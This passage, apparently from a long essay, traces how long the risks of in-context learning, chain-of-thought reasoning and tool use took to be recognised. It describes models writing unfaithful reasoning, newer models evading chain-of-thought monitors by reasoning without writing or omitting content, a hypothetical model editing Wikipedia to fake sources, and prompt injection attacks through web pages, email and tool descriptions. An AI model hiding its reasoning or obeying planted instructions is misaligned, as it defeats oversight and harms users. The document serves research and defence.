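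Scholl, who did not work in machine learning, saw this as a fairly clear case of mesa-optimisation, and as tentative evidence that training tends strongly to produce it. Scholl found the result alarming, and many readers evidently did too, since the post became the forum's most upvoted ever by one measure.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher with a background in reinforcement learning, replied that this was "extremely basic RL theory". Many of the tasks were bandit problems, in which a player must find out which of several slot-machine arms pays best. If the best arm changes from one game to the next, no fixed choice can do well, and any good strategy must try the arms and then favour the best one. Training that rewards good strategies will therefore produce a network whose behaviour depends on what it has just seen. Shah did not mind calling this a separate learning algorithm, and agreed that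 the learning happened in the activations. But Shah objected to readers changing their minds because of it, and called that a failure of the community, not of Scholl.

Bayes' rule makes the point precisely:

new odds = old odds × P(result, if mesa-optimisers are common) / P(result, if they are rare)

If elementary theory predicts the result in both cases, the fraction is close to one and the odds should barely change. Evan Hubinger also rejected Scholl's reading. One commenter who agreed with Shah added that a mesa-optimiser is defined by its internal structure, and the experiments gave evidence only about the network's behaviour.

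Scholl answered that the researchers seemed surprised, and that ignorance of the basics was an unlikely explanation because nearly all of them had published in machine learning before. The RL² paper had described a similar result in similar terms. Another participant worried that Shah's tone would discourage people from reporting such things, and argued that if staff at DeepMind or OpenAI say something that sounds like a discovery of mesa-optimisation, others should hear about it, even if it later turns out to be less than that. Shah replied that some discouragement is desirable, because inaccurate or overconfident claims deserve it. A moderator who had promoted the post withdrew the endorsement without taking a side. One reader, who had at first been excited, made perhaps the most sensible comment, concluding that the result was evidence only for people who had not known enough theory to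 predict it.

Shah was right about the weight of the evidence, but the episode also shows that a finding well known in one field can alarm people in another. Specialists in reinforcement learning had known since 2016 that networks could do this, and because theory predicted it, they had little reason to tell anyone else. Many people whose main concern was unintended learning first heard of it 45 months later. Hubinger and colleagues had already cited RL² in 2019, but evidently few of their readers had understood what it showed.

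### Is it really optimisation?

In December 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues gave the worry some mathematical content. Suppose a prompt contains *N* pairs of inputs *xᵢ* and answers *yᵢ*, and the task is to fit a linear rule to them. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a rule's weights in small steps that reduce the error. Starting from zero, with step size *η*, a single step that reduces the average squared error gives this prediction for a new input *x*:

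prediction = (*η*/*N*) × sum over *i* of *yᵢ* (*xᵢ* · *x*)

With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and a step size of 0.4, the prediction is 0.2 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 6, the right answer for a rule that doubles its input. The formula adds up the example answers, each weighted by how closely its input matches the new one, and a simplified version of attention computes the same kind of sum. A transformer could therefore carry out a step of gradient descent while processing its input, without changing its own weights. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a small transformer with this simplified attention on such problems, it learned to carry out that step. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises later proofs that a refined version of the step is the best such a network can do, and that further layers can carry out further steps.

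In September 2023 the same group published "Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers", a paper about networks trained to predict sequences. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) lists the paper among several lines of evidence for internal optimisation. Another is a finding that some transformers use faster methods than gradient descent.

On a sceptical reading, little of this applies to models such as GPT-3. The match was exact for a single layer of simplified attention, but not for the standard kind. For deeper networks, von Oswald and colleagues had to compare the results with a modified algorithm that had an extra adjustable setting. Their prompts also contained everything needed to work out the answer. By contrast, a prompt that lists the capitals of France, England and Spain does not contain the capital of Germany, so the model must already have stored it, and the examples only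 indicate what sort of answer is wanted. Damai Dai and colleagues did compare in-context learning with retraining in GPT-style models in 2022, but they had set up the retraining to resemble in-context learning, so some of the similarities they reported came from that setup.

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia, a family of open models trained on ordinary text, with copies saved at different points in training. They gave the models patterns made of random word fragments that the models could hardly have memorised. The models followed the patterns, but did worse when the fragments were rare, which should not matter to a general procedure that treats all symbols alike. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither memorisation nor an independent symbolic algorithm. They also found that the ability grew gradually and predictably on harder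 tasks, which is mildly reassuring for anyone worried about dangerous abilities appearing suddenly.

The theory has since moved closer to real models without settling the matter. *Learning without training* (2025) still calls internal gradient descent a hypothesis, and notes that most tests on standard transformers used only prompts of question-and-answer pairs. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), which cites Hubinger and colleagues, extends the idea to standard attention, but claims in its title only that transformers "may" learn this way. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, return to learning from rewards. They prove that attention with suitable weights can imitate a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm when the prompt contains examples with scores. In their tests on several language models, the output shifted towards the high-scoring examples, as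 the theory predicts, but a model that merely copied those examples would presumably do the same.

None of these studies shows an internal optimiser pursuing an aim of its own in the way that Hubinger and colleagues described. Where researchers have found an internal optimiser, its objective is to fit the examples in the prompt, which is what the user wanted. Ten years after RL², researchers in this area have named the risk but have yet to demonstrate it.

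### The lags

Researchers demonstrated the other risk to safety much later, in studies from October 2023 and April 2024 showing that examples in the input can undo a model's safety training. The table gives the lag from each start date to the first of those studies and to the three earlier warnings. Lags are calculated from calendar months, so each can be off by up to a month.

| First appearance | Learner with its own aim, named (June 2019) | Scholl's post on the same risk (August 2020) | Extremist propaganda, named and demonstrated (September 2020) | Undoing safety training, demonstrated (October 2023) |
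|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks (2001) | about 18 years | about 19 years | about 19 years | about 22 years |
| Santoro and colleagues (May 2016) | 37 months | 51 months | 52 months | 89 months |
| RL² and Wang and colleagues (November 2016) | 31 months | 45 months | 46 months | 83 months |
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 4 months | 18 months | 19 months | 56 months |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | −11 months | 3 months | 4 months | 41 months |

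The propaganda risk depends on language models, so its lag should be counted from GPT-2, which makes it 19 months. For most of that time, in-context learning was too weak to be useful to a propagandist. Once GPT-3 made it useful, the risk was recognised in less than four months. For the risk of a learner with its own aim, the 31 months from the RL² paper are a fairer measure than the four months from GPT-2. The warning about that risk was a general argument about learned systems, and its evidence that a network can learn an optimisation algorithm came from recurrent networks, including RL².

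The 56 months in the last column are also misleading, though they look like the worst failure. Nobody could undo safety training before models had it, and neither GPT-2 nor the original GPT-3 had the kind that later chatbots received. ChatGPT, which brought a model with such training to a mass public, came out at the end of November 2022, less than eleven months before the first of the two studies.

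## How long did chain-of-thought reasoning take to be seen as a risk?

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Its starting date is easier to fix than that of in-context learning, because users discovered it by chance in a model that was already in use. People recognised its various risks between two and five years after those users' first results in July 2020. Before most of these risks were recognised, safety researchers had welcomed the ability, because a model that reasons in English might let people read what it is doing.

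### Why writing out the steps helps

To multiply 23 by 47, a person might write 23 × 40 = 920, then 23 × 7 = 161, and add them to get 1,081. A language model that has to answer at once cannot write out these steps. It produces text one piece at a time, passing all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers for each piece. In a standard transformer, a result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only as written text, which limits how many consecutive steps the model can carry out before writing something. Once it has written "920", it can use that result in the next step. Andresen, in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, compares these written steps to a pupil's scratch paper.

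In *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern Branwen (2021) offers a toy model of the effect. If a problem takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one mistake spoils the answer, then

P(right answer) = *p*ⁿ

If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it gets a five-step problem right 59% of the time and a twenty-step problem right 12% of the time. At 99% accuracy per step, those figures rise to 95% and 82%, so a modest improvement in each step makes a large difference to a long calculation. Writing the steps out splits a hard problem into easier ones, which raises the accuracy of each step. Branwen guesses that a similar gain without written steps might need a model more than ten times larger. On this account, small models gain little because they make too many mistakes in each step.

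The toy model is crude because it treats mistakes as independent and permanent, whereas current models often backtrack after an error. But it explains why the same weights can look incompetent or capable depending on whether the prompt leaves room for step-by-step reasoning.

### From a game to a paper

In the summer of 2020, people could use GPT-3 through OpenAI's trial programme for developers or through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which a language model writes the story. According to Branwen, users of both found in July that GPT-3 failed most simple multiplication problems, as OpenAI had reported, but could often solve them if the user staged a conversation with a character who worked through each one step by step. Enthusiasts discussed the trick widely, and members of EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, later rediscovered it.

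Branwen's reading list, the *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, includes a 2026 article by Alex Reisner called "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning". "Invented" is a little strong, because in 2017 Wang Ling and colleagues had already trained a network to write explanations before answering algebra questions. The players on 4chan, an anonymous message board, discovered that a general-purpose model would do something similar on request without having been trained to, and this is the ability that matters here. The July 2020 date depends heavily on Branwen, who took part in these discussions and described the result on a web page about GPT-3.

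Academic researchers were slow to find the technique. In February 2021 Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell recommended prompts that ask a model to split a problem into steps. They gave examples but did not benchmark the effect. In November 2021, 16 months after the players' discovery, Maxwell Nye and colleagues published "Show Your Work", which describes how they taught models to write out intermediate steps in a "scratchpad", such as the carrying in long addition or a line-by-line trace of a short computer program.

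Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave chain-of-thought prompting its lasting name in January 2022. They put a few problems with worked solutions in the prompt, and the model then wrote out its own working for a new problem. In a later version of the paper, this raised the score of PaLM, Google's largest model, from 18% to 57% on a set of grade-school maths problems, without any change to its weights. Google did not announce PaLM until April, but the January version already showed the effect on other models. Models with fewer than roughly 100 billion weights gained nothing or did worse, often writing fluent steps that made no sense.

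In May 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the solved examples weren't needed either. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question raised the accuracy of a later version of GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7% on the same kind of problem. The phrase added far fewer points to the original 2020 model's score on the arithmetic test they tried, so the players had found a weak form of the ability that made the papers famous.

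### What the delay implies for testing

A released model therefore had the ability for well over a year before a paper measured it. OpenAI had tested GPT-3's arithmetic before release, but with prompts that asked for the answer straight away. A score from such a test shows only the minimum a model can do. PaLM is a good example of Branwen's maxim that "sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence". If a rule had required extra safeguards for models scoring above 50% on those maths problems, the prompt would have determined whether the same PaLM weights needed them.

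More careful testing would have helped, but probably not enough. Suppose one prompt in a thousand reveals an ability. A company that tries 200 different prompts will miss it 82% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰), while users who together try 5,000 will miss it less than 1% of the time. Professional testers choose prompts better than chance, but they cannot try a technique that nobody has thought of.

It seems to follow that developers should report a test result as "at least this capable", leave a margin below any safety threshold, and retest old models when somebody finds a better way to prompt them. Retesting is easy to neglect once a newer model is out, and it matters most for models with public weights, because nobody can recall them.

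A tester who discovered chain-of-thought reasoning in 2020 might not have raised an alarm. It made GPT-3 better at multiplication, which is harmless, and the model was still poor at most things that might worry anyone.

### Good news for safety, with a condition

Safety researchers were hopeful at first. In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, offered up to $1.2 million for a collection of text adventures annotated with the "visible thoughts" behind the story. It hoped that training on them would make language models easier to understand. In August 2022 Tamera Lanham set out the idea more generally in a forum post, "Externalized reasoning oversight". If a model can reason well only by writing its reasoning down, people or other programs can read it and step in when the reasoning contains, say, a plan to deceive.

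Lanham also wrote that this depends on the text being the reasoning that actually produces the answer. Researchers call such reasoning faithful. If a model reaches its answer in some other way and the text is just a plausible story, an overseer who reads it will be falsely reassured. Lanham therefore identified the first risk, though mainly as an obstacle to a promising plan.

In May 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by solved examples whose correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A), even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning that supported it. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Across 13 hard tasks, accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The explanations were dangerous because they were persuasive and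 gave readers no reason to suspect that the pattern had influenced the answer.

Two months later, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much models' answers depend on their written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and checked whether the final answer changed. If cutting the reasoning or adding mistakes left the answer unchanged, the reasoning had not determined it. Dependence varied a great deal from task to task. On most tasks, larger and more capable models depended less on their written steps.

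Some researchers go further and doubt that the text should be called reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI reasoning right for the wrong reasons* (2026) describes a study in which removing half of the written steps barely hurt a model's performance, and a position paper in which Subbarao Kambhampati's group asks people to stop treating such text as thought. If they are right about all tasks, the text never revealed much about how these models reach their answers.

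But the toy multiplication problem suggests that whether a model needs the written steps depends on the problem's difficulty. If the model can solve the problem without writing anything, the steps are optional and may play no part in reaching the answer. It has to write down something useful once the problem takes more steps than it can manage before writing. An overseer should therefore worry mainly about how hard a problem a model can solve without writing anything, which several groups began to measure in 2026.

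### The gain in capability

The other early risk is that if writing out steps makes a model better at mathematics, it may also make it better at planning an attack or designing a weapon. By December 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues had described a general version of this risk. They surveyed cheap techniques for improving a model after its main training, including chain-of-thought prompting, and estimated that most of them helped as much as a fivefold increase in training computation. They argued that safety policies should allow for models getting better after release.

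In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering. It solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, compared with 12% for OpenAI's previous leading model. It was also the first OpenAI model to get a "medium" rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in the company's own assessment. OpenAI published that assessment with the model, so there was almost no lag in the public record between the release and the measurement of its risks.

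In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, dates the first convincing results from the company's reasoning research to mid-2023. Pachocki recalls spending the night of those results at the office with a colleague, wondering how to alert people to what they meant. Pachocki was writing three years later and has a stake in the story, but if the account is accurate, some people at OpenAI had grasped how consequential the method might be well over a year before the public could see it work.

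### Losing the ability to read it

Once developers started to rely on reading their models' reasoning, losing that ability became a risk. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt warned in October 2023 that models might come to hide part of their reasoning. The broader warning came on 15 July 2025, when *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) described readable reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) helped write the paper, so people at the leading companies knew of the risk by then.

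UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI came out in the same month as the warning from Korbak and colleagues. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under the code, the evaluation they asked for is filed with the EU's AI Office.

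OpenAI followed with tests in December 2025, in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. One kind of test changes something in the model's situation that affects its behaviour, then checks whether a monitor can detect that effect from the written reasoning. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that the leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable. Monitors did better when they read the reasoning than when they saw only the model's actions, and longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. In March 2026 OpenAI added that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning when told to, and called this good news.

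In May, AISI published a report based on 25 expert interviews, introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*. The report argued that much of today's oversight depends on conditions that are likely to deteriorate unless someone intervenes. Jordan Taylor, one of its authors, personally thought oversight was still in decent shape and that people could usually catch a model deliberately doing something bad.

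When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported in the model's documentation that Astra's chain of thought contained less evidence of misbehaviour than those of earlier models (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*). In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from AISI's tests of new models that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

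凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the model took. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when a tester told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. The study has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

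OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, explains part of the cause. Its researchers found that models reason better without writing when their basic training has gone better, as measured by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(next word, given the text so far))

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Learning to predict answers also gives a model practice at working them out without writing the steps because, as Branwen had pointed out, people rarely show their working in the text that models learn from.

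Developers have been trying to lower perplexity since before GPT-3, and this ordinary way of improving a model also makes it harder to monitor. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link and calls on every leading developer to publish the relationship between perplexity and monitorability for its own models. Changes in design can add to the effect. The post cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes text through the same layers more than once and so fits in more steps before it has to write.

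OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling its reasoning. In March the company had reported that this control fell as developers did more of the later training. The two results may concern different models or methods, but the March result is at least less general than it looked, and so less reassuring. OpenAI cautions that a model's ability to work without written steps and its ability to control them are both imperfect measures of monitorability. Even so, it expects that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

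*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. This improved monitorability in each of three research models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. It is unknown whether the method would work on the largest models, and reasoning that helps to predict an answer might still leave out the motive behind it. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that readable reasoning is one consideration among many. For example, supervising a model's reasoning steps during training may make the model safer in other ways, even if the steps become less candid.

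### The lags

Each lag in the table appears twice, counted from the players' discovery and from the paper by Wei and colleagues.

| Risk | Stage and date | From July 2020 | From January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning is not the real cause of the answer | Named, August 2022 | 25 months | 7 months |
| | Demonstrated, May 2023 | 34 months | 16 months |
| | Measured, July 2023 | 36 months | 18 months |
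| Written reasoning makes models more capable of harm | Named, by December 2023 | 41 months | 23 months |
| | Measured, September 2024 | 50 months | 32 months |
| People can no longer read the reasoning | Named, October 2023 | 39 months | 21 months |
| | Joint warning and EU code, July 2025 | 60 months | 42 months |
| | Measured, December 2025 | 65 months | 47 months |

The two columns always differ by 18 months, the time between the discovery in July 2020 and the paper. Most of that was a delay in noticing the ability. Thousands of hobbyists knew about the trick, but people who did not follow them had no measurements showing that it mattered. The second column, which counts from the paper, is closer to a pure delay in recognising the risk. That delay is short for the first risk, because seven months after the paper Lanham had described both how the ability could be used and how it could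 mislead. July 2020 is still the proper starting date, though an equally early warning may have been lost with some old discussion thread.

Both columns overstate the delay for the risk of losing readable reasoning, because nobody was using that reasoning as a safeguard in 2020. The risk also comes from a different ability, solving hard problems without written steps. Weak forms of that ability are as old as language models, and Lanham and colleagues saw a hint of the trend in 2023. If it first became worrying in Astra, which was public by early September 2026, the lag is negative, because the joint warning came about 14 months earlier. Constantin notes that Pachocki, the chief scientist of the company that built Astra, co-wrote that warning.

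## How long did tool use take to be seen as a risk?

Tool use means that a model operates external software, such as a search engine, a web browser or an email account. One major risk was recognized at about the same time as the capability appeared, and another took 14 months. In a December 2021 paper, OpenAI introduced a model that could browse the web and warned that such a model might do harm there. The first paper to show how attackers could control a model by planting text in the pages it reads came out in February 2023.

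### How a model operates a tool

A language model can only write text, so developers give it a list of commands and build a program that carries out any command the model writes and adds the result to the model's input as text. The model then writes another command or an answer. For example, a model asked which of two composers lived longer might write a command to search an encyclopaedia for the first composer, receive the opening lines of the article, do the same for the second, and compare the dates.

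A model uses a tool by sending commands to a program that carries them out. The commands the program accepts determine what the model can do, so the same model is nearly harmless with a calculator but much more dangerous with access to somebody's bank account. The most flexible tool runs any code the model writes, which has its own risks.

### From mouse clicks to written commands

Other kinds of neural network learned to operate websites before language models did. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) trained agents to complete web tasks with keyboard and mouse actions, by imitating people and by trial and error. Crowdworkers demonstrated the tasks on real websites, but Shi and colleagues recorded the traffic to build an offline copy, where an agent's mistakes could not harm anyone. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu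 and colleagues, 2018) gives booking flights and replying to emails as typical tasks. It notes that a single mistake can ruin the whole sequence of actions, but treats this as a difficulty for training.

Among language models, a Facebook chatbot was the first to use a tool, in mid-2021. It could write a search query and use the documents found, but it could not follow links or take further steps. About half a year later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser that let it do both. At each step, the model received a written summary of the question, its past actions and the visible part of the current page. It had to reply with one of ten commands, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage, and the program ignored anything else. GPT-3 learned the commands from human demonstrations on about 6,000 questions. Judges preferred the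 best model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) put only one to six worked examples in the prompt of Google's PaLM, which then alternated between writing thoughts, issuing commands and receiving the results. In a text game set in a simulated household, the best prompt of this kind succeeded in 71% of games, compared with 45% for the best prompt without the thoughts. From then on, anyone with access to a capable model could connect it to a tool by writing a good prompt and a short program.

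In February 2023 Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, showed that a model could largely teach itself when to use a tool. They had a small open model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict:

*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ *τ*

The researchers kept a call if *L*⁻ − *L*⁺ was at least *τ*, where *L*⁺ is the model's error in predicting the following words with the call and its result, *L*⁻ is its error without the result, and *τ* is a threshold. If only the next word counted, and the result raised that word's probability from 10% to 50%, the error would fall by ln(0.5/0.1), or about 1.6, and the call would pass a threshold of 1. The researchers then trained the model on the text with the remaining calls included.

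With a calculator, the resulting model scored 40.4% on one set of mathematical problems, while GPT-3, about 25 times its size, scored 14.0%. It still did worse than GPT-3 on general-knowledge questions, partly because it could not refine a search that returned poor results. Schick and colleagues list this among several limitations, along with the inability to chain tools together and the computation each call requires, but they list no risk to safety or security. Their tools were harmless, since even the most capable one only searched a stored copy of Wikipedia.

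### The risk that OpenAI named

Nakano and colleagues discussed risk more openly, in a short section on live web access, which WebGPT had both during and after training. They gave the example of a model that can fill in forms and edits Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. The model could learn to do this without a human demonstration. If it tried this by chance and earned a higher reward, reinforcement learning would probably make it do so again.

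The WebGPT paper judged the risk from its model to be very low. WebGPT could only send queries to the Bing search engine and follow existing links, and it seemed far too weak to get around those limits. For the idea that a stronger system might do so, the paper cited *Crystal Society*, a science fiction novel. But it argued that as models become more capable, developers should face a heavier burden of proof before giving them web access, even in training. It also suggested tripwire tests to catch early any model that exploited its access. OpenAI's public announcement repeated the warning, conceded that even searching and following links can have side effects, and said the company was working on internal safeguards.

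Readers of an AI safety forum, many of whom expected developers to keep advanced systems isolated, soon asked whether OpenAI had let an AI "out of the box". One commenter pointed out that following a link should only fetch a page, but on many websites it can log a user out or delete files.

In a longer argument in 2022, a critic agreed that GPT-3 with a browser was not dangerous, but thought that reinforcement learning on the live internet was about the worst direction the field could take. The critic argued that it rewards a model for acting independently where many actions can't be undone, and that it would encourage other developers to train models the same way. A defender, who had discussed these risks with the WebGPT team early in the project, replied that an AI able to do serious harm through a browser could very likely do it without one. The defender preferred weaker models with more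 freedom to act over smarter models whose safety depended on isolation, because people could learn from the weaker models' small failures.

The lag for harmful side effects is about zero, because both sides had seen the risk and disagreed about what to do. Counting from Facebook's chatbot would add about half a year, but that system could not take the kind of action that worried OpenAI's researchers. One could also argue for a negative lag, because Nakano and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* on the dangers of much more capable systems. The Wikipedia example is a better endpoint because it connects a particular harm to a working system.

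The ethics statement in *ReAct*, which may have been added after the first preprint of October 2022, similarly warns that a model with tools could look up private information or take harmful actions. Yao and colleagues therefore limited their model to Wikipedia, which it could not edit, and a simulated shop, where it could not make real purchases.

### The risk that OpenAI missed

These warnings covered harmful actions that a model might learn or choose by itself, but not the possibility that a stranger might tell it what to do. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any tool output as one stream of text. The surrounding program may record where each part came from, but nothing inside the model reliably enforces the difference. If a web page contains a sentence worded as an order, the model may follow it as if the user had written it.

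Nakano and colleagues came fairly close to the problem of attackers writing text for a model to read. They found that WebGPT sometimes quoted highly unreliable websites, and they discussed how to train it to choose better ones. Schick and colleagues thought that a few useless tool results in the training text might even help, because the model would learn not to follow every result blindly. Both groups were considering text that was wrong or irrelevant, rather than text planted by an attacker. Choosing sources more carefully only partly solves the problem of planted text, since attackers can also write on reputable sites that accept contributions from the public.

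The omission did little damage at the time, because an attacker who took control of WebGPT could have done little more than send it to the wrong pages or corrupt its answer.

### From a private report to a public name

Researchers first found prompt injection in applications that had no tools. Many companies built products on GPT-3 by writing a fixed instruction, such as a request to translate, and adding whatever the customer typed. On 3 May 2022 Preamble, an AI safety start-up, told OpenAI privately that the customer's text could override the instruction. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) records that OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and ideas for reducing the risk on 19 May.

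The attack became public on 11 September 2022, when Riley Goodside, who experimented with GPT-3 and posted the results on Twitter, showed that an instruction in a passage submitted for translation could make the model write something else instead. Adding a warning to the original instruction did not help. A day later, Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Willison, a software developer, took the name from SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

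On the 15th people began to hijack a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to promote remote work. Hundreds of them made it post embarrassing or ridiculous messages before it shut down, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Preamble had published its finding in an academic paper only days earlier, according to the same report. Preamble released its correspondence with OpenAI on the 22nd. Jon Cefalu, who had found the flaw at Preamble, explained in a comment under *Prompt Injection Extraction Attacks Against AI Systems* (2022), a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, that secrecy no longer protected anyone because the attack was in the news and people were already using it. OpenAI had known about the flaw for about four months longer than the public.

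Tests soon followed, and in November *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) introduced a framework for trying prompt injection attacks on GPT-3 systematically. In December *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), an analysis for NCC Group, explained that the attacks work because developers join instructions and data, and the model cannot tell them apart. Selvi saw that the consequences would be worse where software acts on a model's output, as when a hate speech filter relies on the model's judgment. But the analysis covers only text that a user types in, and it proved too optimistic in suggesting that several layers of protection could make a successful attack nearly impossible. It advised companies that had not yet adopted such models to wait for a secure one.

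### Instructions hidden in what the model reads

Kai Greshake and colleagues made the connection with tools on 23 February 2023, when they posted the first version of a paper on indirect prompt injection. In this kind of attack, the attacker leaves instructions in a web page, document or email and waits for somebody else's model to retrieve them. The victim is usually the person typing the prompt. A later version, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi et al., 2023), points out that earlier work had assumed this person was the attacker.

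The paper lists many possible harms. An assistant that can read and send email could leak private data, or forward the hostile text to other people's assistants and so spread it like a computer worm. A search chatbot could recommend a fraudulent site, or give a biased summary as confidently as an honest one. Some of this was speculative in early 2023, since few assistants could yet send email. But the later version, which covers GPT-4 and so dates from March 2023 at the earliest, includes attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat. When a user let the chatbot read the page open in the browser, text invisible to the user could affect the chatbot.

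Security specialists noticed the risk quickly. In March, Schneier (2023) recommended the paper to readers in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*. By December 2023, Willison considered function calling, which helps a model write structured requests to other software, one of the most worrying targets for these attacks. A year later, *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) collected working exploits against commercial products from companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google.

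### Later tool standards

In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard format for connecting models to tools that lets any compatible application use any compatible tool. Indirect prompt injection had already been public knowledge for 21 months, so the protocol's lag for that risk is minus 21 months.

The standard also made a more specific attack practical. Every tool comes with a written description, which the model reads to decide when and how to use the tool, and a dishonest supplier can hide instructions in it. Invariant Labs, a security company, described this attack in April 2025, five months after the standard appeared. The attack exploits the same weakness as before, but in a place where users seldom look. Recognising the general flaw shortened the later lags but did not eliminate them, because somebody still had to work out where each new design lets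 in untrusted text.

### Where defences stand

In 2022, Willison first hoped to copy the standard fix for SQL injection, which sends the command and the data to the database separately so that the database can't run the data as a command. OpenAI already had a model that accepted instructions and input separately, but text in the input could still hijack it. By April 2023, Willison thought that truly separating instructions from input was extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models were then designed.

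*Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen, 2025) describes one of the first attempts to train models to resist prompt injection. The work dates from 2022, but the preprint did not appear until September 2025. The researchers placed the user's text between two markers and trained three smaller GPT-3 models to ignore any instructions found there.

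| Model | Hijacking succeeded before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ada (smallest GPT-3 model tested) | 26% | 0% |
| Babbage | 31% | 0% |
| Curie | 18% | 0% |
| Davinci (largest GPT-3 model) | 24% | not tried, because of the cost |
| GPT-2 | 8% | not tried |

These results are less conclusive than they look. The 31% success rate that the abstract gives for the GPT-3 series is the figure for Babbage, the worst affected of the four models. Sandoval and colleagues also conclude that larger models are generally easier to hijack and describe Davinci as four times as vulnerable as Ada, but in their table Davinci is slightly less vulnerable than Ada. The comparison with GPT-2 better supports their conclusion about size, as does their explanation that a model must be able to follow arbitrary instructions before anyone can misuse that ability. The zeros show that training stopped a fixed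 set of attacks, but an attacker who knows about the markers can try to forge them.

In *Prompt Injection, 2022 vs Today* (June 2026), Sandoval concedes that the hope of solving prompt injection by fine-tuning alone proved wrong. Developers now combine several measures, such as training models to prioritize the developer's instructions over other text and filtering inputs and outputs.

If three layered, independent filters each miss one attack in ten, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But an attacker who tries a thousand different attacks still has a 63% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Real filters also aren't independent, because wording that fools one may well fool the next.

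David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the familiar comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a complete fix. Engineers can enforce the boundary between commands and data in a database, which handles the two differently, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text and has no such boundary. Sandoval thinks the comparison holds up better than most, but mainly as a description of the cause. Neither expects current methods to fix the problem completely.

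David C therefore recommends designing systems to assume that some attacks will succeed. At worst, an attacker could then do whatever the model's tools allow, and ordinary software can restrict those tools without having to recognise hostile text. David C takes a simple rule from an online exchange between Willison and another developer, that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. For example, an assistant that reads email from strangers should not have access to any tool its owner wouldn't let a stranger use.

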